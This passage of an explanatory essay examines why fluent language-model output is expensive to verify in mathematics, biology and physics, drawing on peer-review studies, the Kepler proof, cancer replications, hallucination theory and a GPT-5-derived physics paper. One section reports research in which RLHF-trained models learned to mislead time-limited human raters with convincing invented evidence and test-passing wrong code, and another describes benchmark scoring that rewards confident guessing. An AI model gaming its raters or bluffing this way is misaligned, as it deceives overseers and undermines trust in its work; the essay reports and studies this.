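# Why language model output that looks correct is costly to check where checking is slow

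## What a check is, and how long it takes when people did the work

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that writes its output piece by piece, choosing each piece to fit what came before. Language models now write mathematical proofs, research plans, engineering calculations and data analyses, often within minutes, and the results usually read like the work of a competent person. They may still be wrong, so someone has to check them before anyone can build on them. Checking takes seconds for some kinds of work. In mathematics, laboratory science and safety-critical engineering, it takes days to years, as it did before language models existed.

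This is why an expert may reasonably decline to read a proof that a model wrote in ten minutes. Reading it could take weeks, and the expert cannot know in advance whether it contains a mistake on page 40. Experts have long made the same decision about proofs by human authors. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes one such case. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, had sent a number theory journal a sixty-page proof that no three-by-three magic square (a grid whose rows, columns and diagonals all have the same sum) consists of nine different square numbers. The reviewer did not look for an error, explaining that nearly every earlier attempt at this problem had contained a small one somewhere in a long argument, and that hardly any number theorist would volunteer to look for another. The reviewer suggested rewriting the argument in Lean, software that accepts a proof only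 if every step follows by fixed logical rules.

Fukui spent months doing that, with AI agents typing most of the code, and found a gap. The manuscript had shown that certain polynomials are not squares of other polynomials, but the argument needed the stronger claim that they never take square values. The two claims are easy to confuse. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of any polynomial, yet at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square number. The reviewer's prediction was therefore right, but it was based on the record of earlier attempts, and the reviewer had no idea where the error was.

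### Plausibility, correctness and checks

Fukui's manuscript was plausible but wrong. Plausibility is how correct a piece of work looks to a competent reader who has not checked it. Work is correct if its claims hold, for example if the proof is valid, the effect is real, or the design meets its requirements. A check, or verification, is the work of finding out whether an output is correct, whoever or whatever does it.

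Checks miss some wrong outputs. A check's detection rate is the share of wrong outputs it catches, and a false acceptance is a wrong output that passes. If a check catches 30 of 100 wrong papers, its detection rate is 30% and there are 70 false acceptances.

*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) lists the tasks involved in checking a scientific paper: identify the central claims, locate the evidence for each, recover the assumptions (including those the author never wrote down), test whether the evidence supports the claims, judge whether the methods suit the question, and keep track of the limitations. Most of this work is reconstructing the structure of the argument, which the author had in mind but left implicit in the prose. Every reader who wants to verify the paper has to repeat that reconstruction.

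How long a check takes depends on the kind of work. Anyone can check a finished sudoku in a minute or two by looking for repeated digits in the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. A program that comes with a full set of tests is even quicker to check, because the computer runs the tests. A long proof takes longer, because a specialist has to follow each step and supply the ones the author left out. To check a claim that a protein drives tumour growth, a laboratory has to grow cells and wait. A second engineer can redo the arithmetic of a bridge calculation fairly quickly, but confirming that the values assumed for the soil, steel and traffic match the real ones takes surveys and tests. Mathematics, biology and structural engineering are slow-checking fields, in which a reliable check takes at least as long as producing the work.

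### Why some answers are easier to check than to find

Sudoku is one of many problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to recognise. Computer scientists describe such problems using a class called NP. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence that is not much longer than the problem and that a fixed procedure can check quickly. More exactly, there is a polynomial p and a checking procedure V, whose running time is polynomial in the length of x, such that the answer for an input x is yes exactly when V accepts the pair (x, w) for some certificate w no longer than p(|x|). If the problem is whether a sudoku of any size has a solution, the certificate is the filled-in grid.

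The class P contains the problems that a procedure can solve in polynomial time without a certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most complexity theorists believe that NP also contains problems that are not in P, which would mean that for some problems finding an answer is harder than checking one, but nobody has proved it.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei calls the everyday version of this idea "asymmetry of verification". In one of his examples, a team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly tell whether the site works. That quick check only shows that the pages load and the photos appear, and a layperson would not notice a security hole. Another of his examples has almost no asymmetry, because checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much effort as adding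 them.

Wei also points out that people can create the asymmetry by doing work beforehand. A competition problem is trivial to mark with an answer key, and code is quick to check once somebody has written tests that cover enough cases. Preparing the key or the tests takes work too, and they speed up checking only for what they cover. They can't speed up the checking of a new theorem, for example, because it has no answer key.

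### Where the advantage disappears

The definition of NP guarantees a short certificate when the answer is "yes", but not when it is "no". A filled-in grid proves that a sudoku has a solution. Showing that a very large board has none may require working through an enormous number of cases, and no known kind of certificate is short for every such board. Much of what researchers want to establish is negative in this way, for example that no arrangement of spheres is denser, no input crashes the program, or no combination of loads brings the bridge down. A proof of such a claim is a certificate, but it isn't guaranteed to be short. If the proof is in ordinary prose, a reader cannot check it mechanically, because prose leaves steps out.

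A check can only be as definite as the specification behind it, which is the precise statement of what a theorem, program or design is supposed to satisfy. Everyone agrees on what counts as a solved sudoku, but nobody has written down what makes a research plan promising, so two careful experts can examine the same plan and disagree without either having made a mistake. Even in mathematics the specification can be wrong, and a proof can then pass any check of its steps without answering the intended question. In the comments under *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025), a post on a blog about computational complexity, one reader recalls a person who solved a conjecture as stated, when the statement was nothing like what its author had intended.

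Some claims cannot be settled by reading, because the evidence does not exist yet. In Wei's example, anyone can propose in a few seconds that people eat only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to learn whether the diet benefits a general population. A reviewer can judge whether the proposal is plausible given what is already known, but testing whether it works still requires a trial.

### What journal reviewers catch

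The usual check on a scientific paper is peer review, in which an editor asks a few experts, called referees or reviewers, to judge the paper before the journal accepts it. Two experiments at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, measured how many planted errors reviewers noticed.

Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a journal had already accepted, introduced eight areas of weakness, and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 returned a report. On average, the reports commented on two of the eight. The researchers randomly divided the reviewers into five groups to test whether hiding the authors' names or making reviewers sign their reports helped. Neither affected the number of weaknesses found.

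Ten years later, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reported on a larger trial with 607 reviewers and three test papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30% each time. Training some of the reviewers between papers, either face to face or with a self-study package, helped only slightly. These checks were quick; reviewers in a *BMJ* training trial spent a little under two hours on a manuscript, with or without training, according to the meta-analysis *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*.

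The 30% figure probably understates the share of errors that peer reviewers could have found. The experiments counted the errors reviewers reported in each paper, but a reviewer needs only one fatal error to reject a paper. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care who had reviewed the paper with eight planted errors, made this point in a letter to *Times Higher Education*. Her report had listed three fatal flaws, said that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered the editors a fuller list, which they never requested. Other reviewers probably stopped early too.

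That explanation does not cover everyone, though. In the 2008 trial, reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. Fewer than 40% of them noticed the biased randomisation, the error that reviewers caught most often. The rest missed it, and a decision to reject the paper cannot explain why.

Even when a paper goes to several reviewers, they can all miss the same error. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of spotting it, independently of the others, three reviewers will all miss it with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. With the same 30% chance each, the true figure is probably higher, because an error that is hard for one expert to see is usually hard for the next.

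### Refereeing the Kepler conjecture

More time and more referees should improve the odds, and mathematics has a well-documented case in which a journal supplied both. The Kepler conjecture, from 1611, states that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills π/√18, or about 74%, of space. Earlier proofs had failed. Szpiro (2006) recounts in *Proving the Proof* that a mathematics journal published a 100-page proof by Wu-Yi Hsiang in 1993, and that other mathematicians soon found errors in it.

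Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced their proof of the Kepler conjecture in August 1998. It had about 250 pages of text and relied on computer calculations whose code, inputs and outputs took up three gigabytes. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned a dozen referees, where most journals use one to three. According to Szpiro, the referees had to establish that the programs did what the proof needed, which rerunning them would not have shown, and they could not inspect all of the code and data. They tested the material for consistency, reconstructed the reasoning behind each step, and studied the assumptions and logic behind the design of the code. Seminars supporting this work ran for whole academic years.

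In July 2002 the leader of the panel, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that the referees were 99% certain the proof was sound. They had found no errors, but they had not checked every line of code and could not rule errors out. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the journal, wrote to Hales that the referees could not certify the proof and never would, because they had "run out of energy". *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, 2024) says they "became exhausted and quit". The proof appeared in full nearly eight years after submission. By then Hales had started a project to verify all of it with proof-checking software. A large team completed the project in 2014, after an estimated 20 work-years.

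The referees were right about the theorem but not entirely right about the text. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) lists errata to the published version. In *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015), Hales, Adams and colleagues report that they fixed hundreds of small errors, and that the original argument for the "main estimate", the most technically demanding part of the text, contained an error that needed correcting. Their software verified a rewritten proof, so even now nobody can vouch for the original line by line. A dozen experts had worked on the original for years and missed its most significant error, so they could not have known that it was repairable.

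### Repeating experiments in cancer biology

A mathematics referee has the whole argument to read, but checking an experiment properly means doing it again. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology tried to do this for some of the most influential papers in its field, and *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail what this took. The team selected 193 experiments from 53 papers published between 2010 and 2012. Between 2013 and 2020 it completed 50 of them, from 23 of the papers, at about $53,000 per experiment.

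For each paper, the team wrote a protocol and had it peer reviewed before laboratory work began. The process took 197 weeks on average, close to four years, and the experiments took less than half of that time.

| Phase | Mean length (weeks) |
|---|---|
| Designing the replication and writing the protocol | 30 |
| Peer review of the protocol | 19 |
| Preparing the experiments | 12 |
| Running the experiments | 90 |
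| Analysing the data and writing up | 24 |
| Peer review of the results | 22 |

Most of the 143 missing experiments never reached a laboratory. Protocols for 97 experiments went to peer review, 87 passed, and the team started 76. The first obstacle was that the papers did not describe any of the 193 experiments fully enough to repeat without asking the original authors for details, which could be as basic as how many cells to inject into a mouse. For 68% of the experiments, the team could not get the original data, even on request. Some authors went to great trouble to help, but for 32% of the experiments the authors were no help or did not reply.

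Getting materials also caused delays. One group agreed to share a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that the experiment required, but after more than a year the institutions had still not finalised the paperwork, so the team remade the plasmid from scratch. As money and time ran short, the team dropped some viable experiments to finish others that were further along.

Two thirds of the experiments that did start needed changes to the reviewed protocol, and the team could carry out the changes in full for only 41% of those. One plan required tumour cells of which at least 80% expressed a particular gene. The laboratory tried repeatedly, with new cells and suggestions from the original authors, but could not reach that level and gave up. The original paper's claim that killing a certain type of cell makes tumours shrink therefore remained untested. *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports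 in the Reproducibility Project* describes 11 papers for which the planned work was not finished. For four of them, experiments began but produced no outcome, so checking can take years and still not reach a verdict.

Where the team did get results, they were often weaker than the originals. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) compared 158 effects from the 50 completed experiments. When the original paper had reported a positive effect, the median effect in the replication was 85% smaller. The researchers calculated that about 87% of the positive effects they could test this way should have been statistically significant and in the same direction if the replications agreed with the originals, but 43% were. All of these papers had been plausible enough to pass peer review, mostly at journals in the *Nature*, *Cell* and *Science*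 families, and to attract many citations.

The researchers themselves stress that a failed replication does not prove the original wrong. The second laboratory may have made a mistake, or the effect may depend on some condition that nobody recorded, so people can still disagree about the finding after the data are in. For one study of Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, reviewers of the protocol did not object to using somewhat different cell lines from the original ones. After the result came out negative, they pointed to the cell lines as a possible reason.

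### How readers managed without checking everything

A thorough check takes so long that researchers could not do one on every paper they used, and the number theorist Andrew Granville acknowledges this in *Accepted proofs* (2023). Granville was asked to referee a 104-page paper that built on several hundred further pages of recent work. This took weeks, even though Granville is an expert in the field and did not check every detail. Expert referees recognise the standard parts of an argument, see that they look roughly right, and concentrate on what is new. When they find a small slip, they tend to assume that the author can fix it, and they are mostly right.

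Mathematicians disagree about whether checking is the referee's job. In the comments on the blog post on computational complexity, one person thought that referees had to check proofs only in special cases, such as the solution of a major problem, and another called this ridiculous. Fukui cites the mathematician Melvyn Nathanson's opinion that most papers in refereed journals have not really been refereed. Fukui also cites interviews in which editors of leading journals said they judge a paper's importance first, using quick opinions, and its correctness later, in a slower process that does not guarantee the paper is correct.

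Referees relied heavily on reputation for what they didn't check. They could skip a routine calculation by an author who had done many such calculations correctly, which saved a great deal of work but sometimes let errors through. Vladimir Voevodsky, a leading mathematician, discovered years after publishing an important paper that one of its key lemmas was false. He concluded that the error had survived because nobody checks a trusted author's hard technical arguments in detail. Unknown authors lacked this trust. When Yitang Zhang, then little known, claimed a breakthrough on the gaps between prime numbers in 2013, experts at first hesitated to work through such a difficult manuscript. Granville recalls that once they began reading, they quickly saw it was special.

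Mathematicians who used published results caught some of the errors that referees had missed. According to *Accepted proofs*, mathematicians seldom find errors by rereading a paper more carefully. More often, someone applies a result, derives something false or suspiciously strong, and traces the problem back to the error. This is a good check on important theorems, because many people use them. It is unlikely to find errors in a paper that nobody builds on, though those errors also do less harm.

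Readers also took the writing itself as evidence that a paper was correct. If a paper used the field's terms correctly, cited the right earlier results and dealt with the obvious objections, its author probably understood the subject, and so had probably worked through the details. This inference could fail, as Voevodsky's lemma shows, but it was good enough for deciding which papers deserved weeks of attention, partly because, as Ma observes, producing a plausible paper used to take expertise and time.

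## Why the text looks right whether or not it is

A language model can learn an expert's style without the expert's judgement. In pretraining, the model learns to continue passages from a very large collection of text. In post-training, developers adjust it to give more useful answers, partly by rewarding answers that people or automatic tests score highly. In both stages, a wrong answer that looks right can do nearly as well as a correct one.

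### Learning the form of expert writing

During pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a passage, and the training procedure adjusts it to make the piece that actually follows more probable. The habits of expert writing recur in a huge number of passages. For example, proofs introduce their notation before using it, and engineering reports give the loads before the stresses. The model gets much more practice at these habits than at telling whether a particular lemma is true, because the sentences around a false lemma can look just like those around a true one.

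In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates, all in the requested format.

Their explanation compares writing a statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. Half of the statements in a judging test are valid, and half are random errors from E. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as "judged valid" when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The researchers prove that

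err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of test statements it misjudges, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration that is normally small after pretraining.

Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday and gives all 365 dates the same probability. One date is valid and 364 are errors. Each date's probability, 1/365, is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as an error and gets the valid half of the test wrong. With err_iiv = 1/2 and δ = 0, the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%.

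The result holds even if the training text contains no errors. A model could avoid errors by always answering "I don't know", but then it would fit the text poorly. For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Spelling does follow patterns, and models rarely misspell words.

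The phrasing and layout of a research paper follow regular patterns, as spelling does, so a model can learn them from examples. A measured value from an obscure source is more like a person's birthday, which can't be worked out from patterns. The validity of a new proof step falls between the two, because it follows rules but the model may have learned them badly. Kalai and colleagues list this kind of poor learning as a separate cause of error. The formula covers only pretraining, and post-training can reduce these errors.

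### Training on human approval

A common method of post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare answers, and developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict those judgments. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. If the raters cannot tell a convincing wrong answer from a right one in the time they have, both earn the same reward.

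In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks with known answers to measure how RLHF affects people's ability to judge a model's outputs. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 people hired online had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. The raters judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without knowing which was which.

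The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, using either a reward model based on users' general preferences between chatbot answers or one that imitated people's judgements of arguments in this task. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

After RLHF, the share of outputs that raters approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share that were correct barely changed. Raters made more mistakes overall, and in particular accepted more of the wrong outputs.

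| Task and reward | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgements | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The outputs had changed, and the raters had not become lazier. The students spent slightly longer on programs from after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and raters found its invented evidence more convincing. Wrong programs from before RLHF often failed the first test a student wrote. After RLHF, some passed every test the students wrote, and the code was harder to read, so the students depended on those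 tests even more.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the trained model misled raters far less often, so the problem came from the reward. But rewarding correctness requires checking every training answer. Software can check a short program or a numerical answer. Checking a long proof or a biological hypothesis would take experts working without a time limit, which is too expensive for large-scale training.

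The experiment is two years old and used small models and strict time limits, so its percentages are weak evidence about a referee who spends weeks on a proof written by a current model. Later work describes the same incentive more generally. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), reward models learn raters' preference for confident, fluent answers over hedged ones, and using another language model as the judge makes the problem worse.

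### Scoring that rewards a guess

Developers also choose between models by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Many benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, so guessing has a higher expected score than "I don't know" whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a student bluffing in an exam. They point out that a model that never answers "I don't know" will outscore an otherwise similar model that does.

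The scoring can change this. AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, has an index that subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a correct one, and leaves the score unchanged when the model declines to answer. If a guess has probability p of being right, the average gain from guessing is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is positive only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

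The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 20. Its rate is 20 out of 40, or 50%. A model with 90 right answers, 9 wrong ones and one refusal has a rate of 90%, although it gives fewer wrong answers in total. The rate therefore measures how a model responds when it can't answer correctly, but not how often that happens.

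In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for the newer GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The lowest rate it had listed earlier in the year was 17%, for xAI's Grok 4.20. This range suggests that developers have a lot of control over guessing. Some of the incentives have also changed. The firm's main index now gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on these questions and 5% to not guessing, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. But these are short factual questions. A model that declines to guess a date may still write an unjustified step in a long proof, where nothing prompts it to flag uncertainty at each step.

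### The signs readers used

An expert who skims an unfamiliar manuscript looks for signs of where it might be wrong. Clumsy prose, odd notation or a missing reference makes them suspect the whole paper, and a hedge or a sudden change of pace often marks a step the author found difficult.

Prose and notation are now the least useful of these signs, because they are what models learn best in pretraining. The mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science, in *Proof by intimidation*, that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible mathematical writers too, and emphasised the wrong things, but that "AI has broken that signal."

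References still help a little in judging whether the text is right. A model can list the famous papers on a topic, so only a reader who knows a less famous paper that belongs there can learn anything from a gap in the list. Hesitation has become an unreliable sign of weak points because training often rewards confidence, and referees have found that AI proofs tend to be brief at the hardest steps.

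A reader who treats that last habit as a warning will also get false alarms. In August 2026 OpenAI released a proof of a result in quantum information theory that Henry Yuen, who had proved a weaker version in 2016, had long wanted to see. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) complains that the write-up spends pages on routine setup and then introduces the key idea deep in the paper, as if it were obvious. Normally this would make Yuen suspect that the authors were hiding something. But the proof came with a formalisation in Lean and Yuen presumes it is correct, so the odd emphasis reflected the model's writing style rather than an error.

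Whether a sign of correctness is useful depends on how much more often it appears in correct work than in wrong work. Suppose that half of all manuscripts are correct, and that 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones are well written. Out of 100 manuscripts, 45 correct ones and 15 wrong ones are well written, so a well-written manuscript is correct 75% of the time. If 90% of the wrong manuscripts are well written too, the figure drops to 50%, and good writing no longer helps the reader judge whether a manuscript is correct.

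### Obvious errors and elusive errors

Some errors are much easier to see than others. Pang, Cheng and colleagues measured this with AI descriptions of images in *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations* (2026). They gave 40 volunteers up to 15 seconds per description to find any wrong word, and five people judged each description. The researchers called an error obvious if at least four of the five found it, and elusive if at most two did, or if three did but slowly. Everyone noticed the mistake when a description called a sky "cloudless". Only 20% noticed when another wrongly said that a boat was made of wood, and half of the participants had answered within 2.3 seconds because they saw no reason to look again.

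The distinction applies to research as well as to these quick judgements about pictures. Citing a lemma that doesn't exist is an obvious error in a proof, while carefully proving a slightly different statement from the one in the theorem is an elusive one. A reader can check every line of the second proof without finding a mistake. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a test of advanced proof writing, only 2.1% of the failures of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were structural errors, such as incomplete arguments or wrong references to earlier steps. In 43.6%, the model had misread the problem or set out to prove the wrong thing.

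When developers remove the obvious errors, the average remaining error takes longer to find. Suppose a model's outputs contain 80 errors that take five minutes each to find and 20 that take ten hours each. The average is about two hours. If a new model avoids 70 of the five-minute errors but none of the ten-hour ones, 30 errors remain, and the average is about 6.7 hours. The new model makes 70% fewer errors, but finding all of its errors takes only 3% less time.

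The reader may even have more work than before, because a referee who finds no obvious fatal error has to keep reading. Automatic checkers have a similar difficulty. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three language models checked mathematical solutions and found errors more easily in the work of the weakest of the three than in that of stronger models.

### A physics paper built on an idea from GPT-5

In late 2025 *Physics Letters B* published a paper by Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University. Hsu explains in *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI* that the main idea came from GPT-5. Hsu had co-written a paper in 2014 and was testing models by asking about it when GPT-5 suggested a new way to approach its subject. OpenAI executives pointed to the result as evidence that AI could contribute original ideas to physics.

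Hsu (2025), in *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, asks whether a nonlinear version of quantum mechanics can be compatible with relativity. In a nonlinear theory, the Hamiltonian, the operator that determines how a quantum system changes over time, depends on the system's current state, whereas in standard quantum mechanics, which is linear, it does not. Relativity has no universal "now", so spacetime can be sliced into successive moments in many ways, and a theory's predictions must not depend on which way is chosen.

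GPT-5 proposed using a formalism from the 1940s and 1950s that allows any slicing. Take two points, x and y, too far apart for light to travel between them. Moving the slice forward slightly at x and then at y must lead to the same state as moving it at y first. From this requirement the paper derives the condition

[H(x), N_y] + [N_x, H(y)] + [N_x, N_y] + iħ(δ_yN_x − δ_xN_y) = 0

H is the ordinary Hamiltonian density, and N is the state-dependent term that makes the theory nonlinear. Square brackets stand for the difference between applying two operators in one order and in the reverse order. The last part describes how moving the slice at one point changes N at the other.

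The paper applies the condition to three nonlinear theories, and two fail. The third, based on a 1989 proposal by Steven Weinberg, passes as long as operators at distant points can be applied in either order. Hsu argues that this property, called microcausality, breaks down over time in a nonlinear theory, which casts doubt on Weinberg's version as well.

All of this looked sound. The paper used standard notation, confirmed its condition with a second calculation, and cited the best-known earlier work. The journal's referees accepted it. According to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*, Hsu had one model propose each step and another check it, and added two more models for the final rounds. In a blog post, *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, complained that physicists had answered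 the question 35 years earlier, but at first he too saw "no reason to doubt the actual math".

Oppenheim then looked more closely and updated the post on 7 December to report a worse problem. *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (Oppenheim, 2025) shows that the condition tests for locality rather than nonlinearity. A theory is local if the Hamiltonian at each point involves only what is at that point.

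| | Local theory | Nonlocal theory |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Passes | Fails |
| Nonlinear | Passes | Fails |

The two theories that failed GPT-5's condition in Hsu's paper were both nonlocal, and a linear theory with the same defect would have failed too. Weinberg's theory is local, so it passes, although Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had shown around 1990 that such theories allow signals faster than light. Their argument uses entanglement, in which measuring one particle immediately affects what can be predicted about another. Suppose Alice and Bob share two entangled particles whose spins always point in opposite directions. Before any measurement, the average of Bob's spin is zero, and so is the nonlinear term in Bob's Hamiltonian. If Alice measures a spin pointing up, Bob's average immediately becomes −1 and the term is no longer zero, however far away Bob is. GPT-5's condition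 does not account for this change.

The microcausality argument was a second weak point, and Diósi's *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"* identified a mistake in it in February 2026. The operator that moves the system forward in time depends on the starting state, but once that state is fixed, it is an ordinary unitary operator, which preserves microcausality. Diósi accepts that nonlinear theories allow faster-than-light signals when someone makes a measurement, but argues that the equation itself still gives the same result for every slicing, whereas Oppenheim counts the signalling as a violation of relativity. On Oppenheim's view, the paper is right that Weinberg's theory conflicts with relativity but gives the wrong reason, while on Diósi's view its central claim is false.

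A specialist noticed the main problem only after reading the paper twice and asking whether a correct-looking condition answered the question in the title. Oppenheim reports that GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all missed the error when asked to review the paper. They recognised it only after explicit prompting, when a person had already done the slow work of finding it. GPT-5.1 then called the objection "exactly the right one". This fits a remark in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) that errors are easier to confirm than to find.

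Hsu replied in the comments under *We are in the era of Science Slop*. David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran had designed one of the failing theories to avoid the Gisin–Polchinski problem, and Hsu suggested that it fails the new condition because that condition is "more powerful than you think". Hsu also wrote that the question deserved a closer look using quantum field theory, since researchers were still proposing nonlinear models. The comment did not address the objection about locality.

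Other physicists were less dismissive than Oppenheim. Kajuri, in *AI's First Physics Paper*, accepts the point about locality but thinks the condition could still help rule out theories like Kaplan and Rajendran's, where the nonlocality is hard to see. Kajuri also points out that in 1999 Charles Torre and Madhavan Varadarajan showed that the formalism breaks down in more than two dimensions, even for the simplest kind of field. Their paper has over 100 citations, but Hsu's paper does not cite it. In a comment on Kajuri's article, Hsu answered that their result concerns changes between distant slices and does not affect the small local changes in the new condition.

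It is also unclear how much of the error came from GPT-5. The model proposed the condition, but Kajuri could not tell whether the microcausality argument came from the model or from Hsu. Hsu disclosed the model's role in the companion article and has warned about this kind of failure. The Decoder quotes Hsu's prediction that non-experts who use AI in frontier research will produce "large volumes of subtly incorrect output".

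### People also write persuasive errors

One could object that none of this is new, and the physics case partly supports that. *Unitary equivalence of Schrödinger and Heisenberg pictures survives in nonlinear quantum mechanics* (Diósi, 2026) describes the idea behind the faulty microcausality step as "folklore" among physicists, who had been repeating the mistake long before GPT-5. The paper gives a general proof against the idea for theories like Weinberg's. When Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, newspapers around the world reported it as a triumph. According to Live Science, a reviewer then found a serious flaw, which took Wiles another year to fix. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder told FirstPrinciples that some theorists already produce papers by adjusting parameters until a model works, which she called "pretty much an automated process".

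The objection is right that human experts also make elusive errors, and reviewers missed most of the planted errors in the *BMJ* experiments. But wrong work is now well written more often. Wiles's first proof was persuasive because he was an outstanding mathematician and most of the argument was sound. Someone who knew little number theory could not have written 100 pages that looked like it. With a language model they can, so readers can no longer use the quality of the writing to set aside most of the wrong manuscripts.

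Oppenheim gives another reason to treat the two cases differently, arguing in *We are in the era of Science Slop* that even uninteresting human papers help sustain a community of researchers, who train students and pass on their judgement about which work matters. This may be a good reason to tolerate weak papers by people, but it does not make their errors easier to find.

Human authors and language models learn to handle doubt differently, which affects checking. Kalai and colleagues observe that people bluff in exams too, but learn outside school that admitting uncertainty is useful. Most tests of language models still resemble exams. A mathematician who hides a doubtful step risks embarrassment if a colleague finds it, so many authors point out the steps they are unsure of, and a referee can start there.

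## When checking costs more than the output is worth

When readers can no longer reject wrong manuscripts by their style, they have to check more of them, and the checking may cost more than the correct manuscripts are worth. This depends mainly on the cost of producing an output, the cost of checking it, and the hit rate, the share of outputs that are correct.

### The cost of one correct result

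Suppose someone produces attempts and checks each one until an attempt turns out to be correct, using a check that never makes mistakes. With a hit rate of h, this takes 1/h attempts on average. If each attempt costs g to produce and c to check, then

cost per correct result = (g + c) / h

The table applies this to two invented tasks. The first could be a short program that comes with tests, and the second could be a biological claim that would take six months of laboratory work to check.

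| Task | Producer | Hours to produce | Hours to check | Hit rate | Hours per correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check | Person | 8 | 0.5 | 90% | 9.4 |
| Quick check | Model | about 0 | 0.5 | 30% | 1.7 |
| Slow check | Person | 10 | 1,000 | 20% | 5,050 |
| Slow check | Model | about 0 | 1,000 | 20% | 5,000 |
| Slow check | Model | about 0 | 1,000 | 10% | 10,000 |

On the quick task, the model is wrong 70% of the time and still cuts the cost by more than 80%. On the slow task, a model that is right as often as the person cuts the cost by only 1%, and one that is right half as often nearly doubles it. To match the person's cost, the model needs to be right about 5% of the time on the quick task and 19.8% of the time on the slow one.

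When checking takes nearly all of the time, making production instant saves almost nothing, and whether the model helps depends on its hit rate. On the slow task, instant production saves 50 hours per correct result, while raising the model's hit rate from 10% to 11% saves about 900 hours.

Generating text costs much less than checking it, even when software does the checking. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven language models write 5,880 false or misleading news articles and had an AI agent with web search check them. On average, an article cost 1.45 US cents to generate and 17.86 cents to check, a ratio of 12.4. The ratio ranged from 3.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 169 for Grok 4.1 Fast, mainly because the models' prices differed, while checking cost between 15 and 22 cents whichever model wrote the article. These figures leave out the most expensive checks, because the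 agent could not settle claims that required an expert or private data.

### Review time in office work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) made a similar calculation for ordinary professional work. It collected tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a legal document. For 220 of them, an expert took an average of 404 minutes to do the task and 109 minutes to assess a model's version. GPT-5 produced its version about 90 times as fast as the expert.

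Most of that advantage disappears once someone has to review the result. Suppose an expert tries the model once, reviews the output, and does the whole task by hand if the output is not good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H

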